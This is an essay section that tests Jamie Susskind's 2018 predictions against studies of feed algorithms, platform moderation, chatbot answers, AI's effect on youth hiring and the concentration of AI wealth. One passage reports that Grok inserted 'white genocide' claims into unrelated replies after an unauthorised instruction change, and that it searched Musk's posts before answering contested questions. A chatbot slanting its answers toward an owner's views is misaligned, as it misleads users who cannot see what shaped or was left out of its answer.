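Academics ran the first large tests with Meta during the 2020 American election and found almost no effect on users' political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the algorithm's selection with a newest-first feed for some Facebook and Instagram users. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more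 than two-thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half. The users' political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the filter bubble idea, which Susskind had invoked when he described people being "polarized into little groups". In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics from about 54% of the feed to 36% for three months. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects. They also found that only about a fifth of American users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

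Targeted advertising, the subject of his Cambridge Analytica example, was no more effective. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the same election. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, views of the candidates or polarization. Most presidential ads had gone to people who already supported the party paying for them.

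These results weaken the popular claim that feeds and microtargeting decide elections, but they have limits. Meta helped shape the research questions, and the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said this affected the project's overall independence, though he considered the studies rigorous. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, so the comparison group did not see the usual algorithm. The most important limit is that each experiment took something away from people who had already been using the platforms for years.

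Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did not need the company's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. Some people had posts with at least four of these signs moved down their feeds, while others saw more such posts.

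After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American partisan feeling. That comparison makes a small shift sound large, and a one-week experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts. The experiment does show that the selection of posts affects how people feel about the other party, even though switching off the whole algorithm appears not to.

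Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for the difference. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off changed no political attitudes, just as on Facebook, but switching it on did. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president.

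The likely reason is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept seeing afterwards. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. An experiment that switches the algorithm off leaves people still following those activists. The finding depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and they may differ from other users in unmeasured ways. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other side did not change.

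This pattern fits Susskind's claim to the Carnegie Council that filtering "tells us what to care about and what to ignore". X's algorithm changed which issues people cared about and how they saw current events, but not their party identity. His claim has some experimental support in 2026 that it lacked at the end of 2024, but the effects are modest and come from one platform.

### Who decides what people see

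Platforms' power to choose what appears is easier to see in the fights over content moderation, meaning their decisions to remove, label, demote or promote posts. Susskind can't take credit for foreseeing that platforms would decide who may speak, because Facebook, YouTube and Apple had removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones the month before Susskind's book came out. A much bigger ban came on January 8, 2021, when Twitter permanently banned President Trump, who had about 88 million followers, two days after his supporters stormed the US Capitol. Facebook and YouTube suspended him too.

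Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and restored Trump's account the next month after polling users. Meta and YouTube let Trump return in early 2023. Two people's preferences now mattered a great deal, as Susskind had feared. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had changed the system to boost Musk's posts after his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. In July 2024 Musk endorsed Trump and used the platform to campaign for him.

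However, the bias that Gauthier and colleagues measured cannot simply be attributed to Musk. They ran their experiment a year before the endorsement, and they cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before he owned the company.

Governments tried to take some of this power. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but its majority said that a platform exercises free speech when it chooses and arranges posts for a feed. Five days earlier, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the court had rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about misinformation. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.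 These rulings make it hard for American legislators to dictate by law what a feed shows, and hard for anyone to sue officials who pressure platforms in private.

Pressure of that kind may have influenced Meta. On January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, the company announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with notes written by users. Trump had threatened its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with prison. When a reporter asked whether his threats had led to the change, Trump said "probably". Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts. Zuckerberg presented the new policy as a return to free expression, and he had complained about fact-checking before, so pressure may not fully explain the change.

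European laws imposed more formal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create for public debate, and to offer a feed not based on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. It issued its first penalty in December 2025, fining X €120 million over its misleading blue ticks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data. None of these faults concerned which opinions X promoted.

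Britain's Online Safety Act resembles the enforceable standards Susskind later recommended. Its main duties took effect during 2025. Early penalties were small, including £20,000 for the message board 4chan that October, and were mostly against obscure sites.

The United States went furthest with TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the data TikTok collected, so it did not rule on whether a government may force a sale to change what a feed shows.

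Susskind predicted that both the state and the large technology companies would gain power, and both have. He said less about how they would fight over it, as when a company silenced a president in 2021 and four years later paid him what amounted to damages. The result is much the same for users, who have no say in what they see whether a platform follows its owner's whim or gives in to a politician's threat.

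### When the filter writes the answer

In 2018 Susskind anticipated platforms' power over perception, but not the form it takes in chatbots. While a feed or search page selects and ranks things that other people wrote, a chatbot writes the answer itself. It therefore also determines which facts appear, how they are phrased and whether any disagreement is mentioned. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell what it left out.

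Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results to American users in May 2024. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced a summary and 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of the searches that produced one. Some of the difference in clicks on ordinary results may arise because summaries appear for simple questions that need no further reading.

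Errors in an assistant's answer therefore matter more than errors on a page of links. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Newer models may do better, but people would also have less reason to check a more accurate assistant's sources.

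An owner can also steer a chatbot more easily than a feed, by adding a few sentences to its standing instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which it then published. Two months later, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects.

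People learned of that episode because Grok displayed its searches. Users can compare chatbots from rival companies, which limits what any one owner can do, but few people ask a second chatbot the same question. The remedy in the Digital Services Act is also hard to apply to chatbots. Someone who distrusts a feed can ask to see posts in date order, but there is no equivalent setting for a chatbot's answer.

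## Did AI take away work and concentrate wealth?

Susskind gave two chapters of *Future Politics* to the economy, "Technological Unemployment" and "The Wealth Cyclone". Mass job loss is probably his most dramatic prediction, but he did not raise it in his interview with the Carnegie Council or, a few weeks later, in the Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018). In both interviews he talked instead about algorithms that decide who gets a job. The best account of his economic argument is Richard Coughlin's review of the book, which E-International Relations published in February 2019.

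### From lost tasks to the end of work

The argument is that employers need fewer people as digital systems learn to do more of the tasks that make up a job. Politicians usually respond by telling workers to retrain, but Coughlin reports that Susskind expected this advice to make less and less sense. As machines improve, they become more likely to learn the worker's new job too. If that eventually happens to most people, jobs can no longer supply their income, status and meaning.

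Susskind was fairly optimistic about replacing income lost to automation. According to getAbstract's summary of *Future Politics*, he thought automation would create enough prosperity for governments to expand their safety nets. Those payments would replace lost income more easily than the status and meaning people get from work.

Many economists would object that the argument leaves out how automation can increase demand for workers. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, describes how AI can replace workers but can also make them more productive, which may lead firms to hire more of them. In earlier waves of automation, people moved to work that machines could not do, and wages rose. Susskind's prediction therefore depends on AI becoming so general that little such work remains.

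Neither Coughlin nor getAbstract reports a date or an unemployment rate for this prediction. When the Centre for Public Impact asked how far ahead he was thinking, Susskind said that he tried to focus on "10 years hence", and then spoke of the next 10 or 20 years. He was describing technology in general, but if the same horizon applies to jobs, it runs from 2028 to 2038. Low unemployment in 2026 can't refute a forecast with that horizon. A high rate would not have confirmed it without evidence of the cause. The pandemic, for example, pushed the American rate to 14.8% in April 2020.

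### Jobs so far

American unemployment was 3.7% when the book came out in September 2018 and 4.1% in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That loss suggests hiring has stalled, but mass unemployment had not arrived by November 2026.

Employers attribute few layoffs to AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. The count depends on the reasons companies give, and some may blame AI rather than admit that business is bad.

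The unemployment rate can also miss early damage, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. It leaves out a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of AI among young people, who are usually the ones applying for new jobs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) presents the most detailed evidence of harm. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three.

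For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. If those jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, there would have been 110, so the shortfall was 19%. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample rose about 6%.

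*Generative AI* (October 2026), an article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in French hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

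However, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Fewer employees were also leaving their jobs. When fewer people leave, a firm has fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can fall sharply while the number of employees stays the same. This is bad for a 23-year-old looking for a first permanent job, but it is much less severe than the mass unemployment that Susskind predicted.

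Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The American result depends on growth in less exposed jobs, so Canada's decline in both kinds of job points to a weak economy more than to AI.

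### Chatbots or interest rates

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to measure because it was released while interest rates were rising. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates from near zero in March 2022 and took them above 5% in 2023. Higher rates hurt firms that depend on investment, including many technology companies, which had also hired heavily during the pandemic. These firms employ many programmers and office staff, whose jobs rank high on measures of exposure to AI. A fall in their hiring would therefore look much the same whether AI or higher interest rates caused it.

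A general slowdown would also hurt young applicants first, because firms usually find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI weakened in the United States and Britain from 2022. That timing fits the rise in interest rates at least as well as it fits the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

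Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address other explanations for the employment gap they found. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for exposure to interest rates and for remote work. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, they separated jobs in which AI mostly replaces human tasks from jobs in which it mostly assists. Youth employment fell in the first group while employment in the second was flat or rising, a difference that interest rates alone would not obviously produce.

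But the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI. The paper's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The researchers call their results descriptive, which seems right. AI is a plausible cause of some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

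Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would not be enough to show whether AI took away work, because firms that are already growing or struggling may be more likely to adopt it. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Overall, firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

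### Which work changed first

Writing was among the first kinds of work to show an effect. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) studied freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, those in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. In France, accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are the most exposed to AI, according to *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026). Women hold 63% of the most exposed jobs, compared with about half of all jobs.

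Susskind's general claim covers office work, since he never limited his "increasingly capable systems" to manual tasks. But he did not say that office workers would be affected before drivers and factory hands, and the examples readers took from the book involved physical machines. Shepherd Express asked what would happen when 3D printers made factory workers unnecessary, and getAbstract wrote of robots replacing people.

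The most likely reason for the order is that language models learn from text. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from books. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on skills learned through practice. Some manual trades have gained from AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

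### Who reads the résumés

Susskind gave no source when he told the Carnegie Council that people never see 72% of résumés. He may have taken the figure from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), which contains the same number. He was more careful by September 2019, when, according to notes from his talk at NEXT19, he said only that "many CVs" go unread.

The vaguer version is easier to support. Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers* (2021), and found that over 90% of employers used software to filter or rank applicants. Recruiters may still read the top-ranked résumés, or all of them. Employers rarely publish how many applications their staff never open, so the 72% figure can't be used as a baseline for measuring change.

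Regulators and courts have since taken up discrimination by hiring software. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which accused it of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A larger case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company for discrimination after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software without success. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join his age claim.

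In 2018, Susskind told the Carnegie Council that a trusted third party could "lift the bonnet" of an algorithm and certify it without revealing how it worked. New York City has tried something similar since July 2023, when it began requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs qualify.

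The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and therefore requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Susskind was right that automated hiring would become a question of justice, but authorities have been slow to enforce rules on it.

### The wealth cyclone

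Susskind argues that if machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to whoever owns them. Owners can spend their profits on better technology, which earns them still more, and intellectual property law stops others from copying that technology. Coughlin compares the result to America's Gilded Age, whose monopolies led to antitrust law, and says that Susskind's argument may call strong private property rights into question.

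This would make the bigger safety nets he hopes for harder to achieve. Governments could pay for them only by taxing the same owners, who would by then have a great deal of money to spend on resisting. The reviewers report no date or threshold for either the jobs forecast or the wealth cyclone, but the wealth cyclone could appear earlier because it does not require mass unemployment.

Labour's share of American income has fallen, as Susskind expected. Employees' pay and benefits made up roughly 53% of gross domestic income in 2018 and about 51% in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 they made up 49.6%, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026).

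AI probably explains little of this. The share was above 58% around 1970 and had already fallen substantially before language models existed. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". An effect of that size can't account for a fall of more than three percentage points since 2018.

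The AI industry is highly concentrated. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, though the total depends partly on accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its sample of large AI systems rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of that computing power was in the United States.

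Revenue is not the same as wealth, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter. Much of what AI developers spend goes to chip suppliers. Nvidia, the main supplier, was worth less than $200 billion when *Future Politics* came out, and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. The gains of Nvidia's shareholders are a better example of the wealth cyclone than OpenAI's finances are.

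Open-weight models are the best evidence against Susskind here. Their makers publish the models' trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The leading one in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model that month. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

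The owner of the best model can't charge whatever it likes if competitors give away one that is nearly as good, so users get more of the benefit. Patents have mattered less than Shepherd Express expected when it predicted that wealth would pass from labourers to patent holders. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most language models, but its rivals use it freely. Computing power is much harder to copy. The largest open models need expensive servers, and a company that releases one model can keep the next to itself. Ownership of algorithms has therefore spread more widely than Susskind expected, but the machines that run them have become concentrated among fewer owners.

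### Chips, water and electricity

Two of Coughlin's criticisms of the book bear on who ends up owning those machines. He argued that Susskind neglected rivalry between states by writing as though the digital lifeworld would grow inside a single capitalist society. His example was a war in space, in which anti-satellite weapons would cripple the systems that digital life relies on. He also argued that Susskind had "no account of nature", although digital technology depends on extracting resources.

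The rivalry has been mainly over chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). American export policy may therefore affect how many strong open-weight models the rest of the world gets. Governments also decide who may own the technology,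 which is missing from a theory in which wealth simply flows to its owners.

Coughlin's point about nature has also held up, though in a milder form than he had in mind. He thought the global ecology might be close to collapse, and asked what openings for democracy the crisis could create. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).
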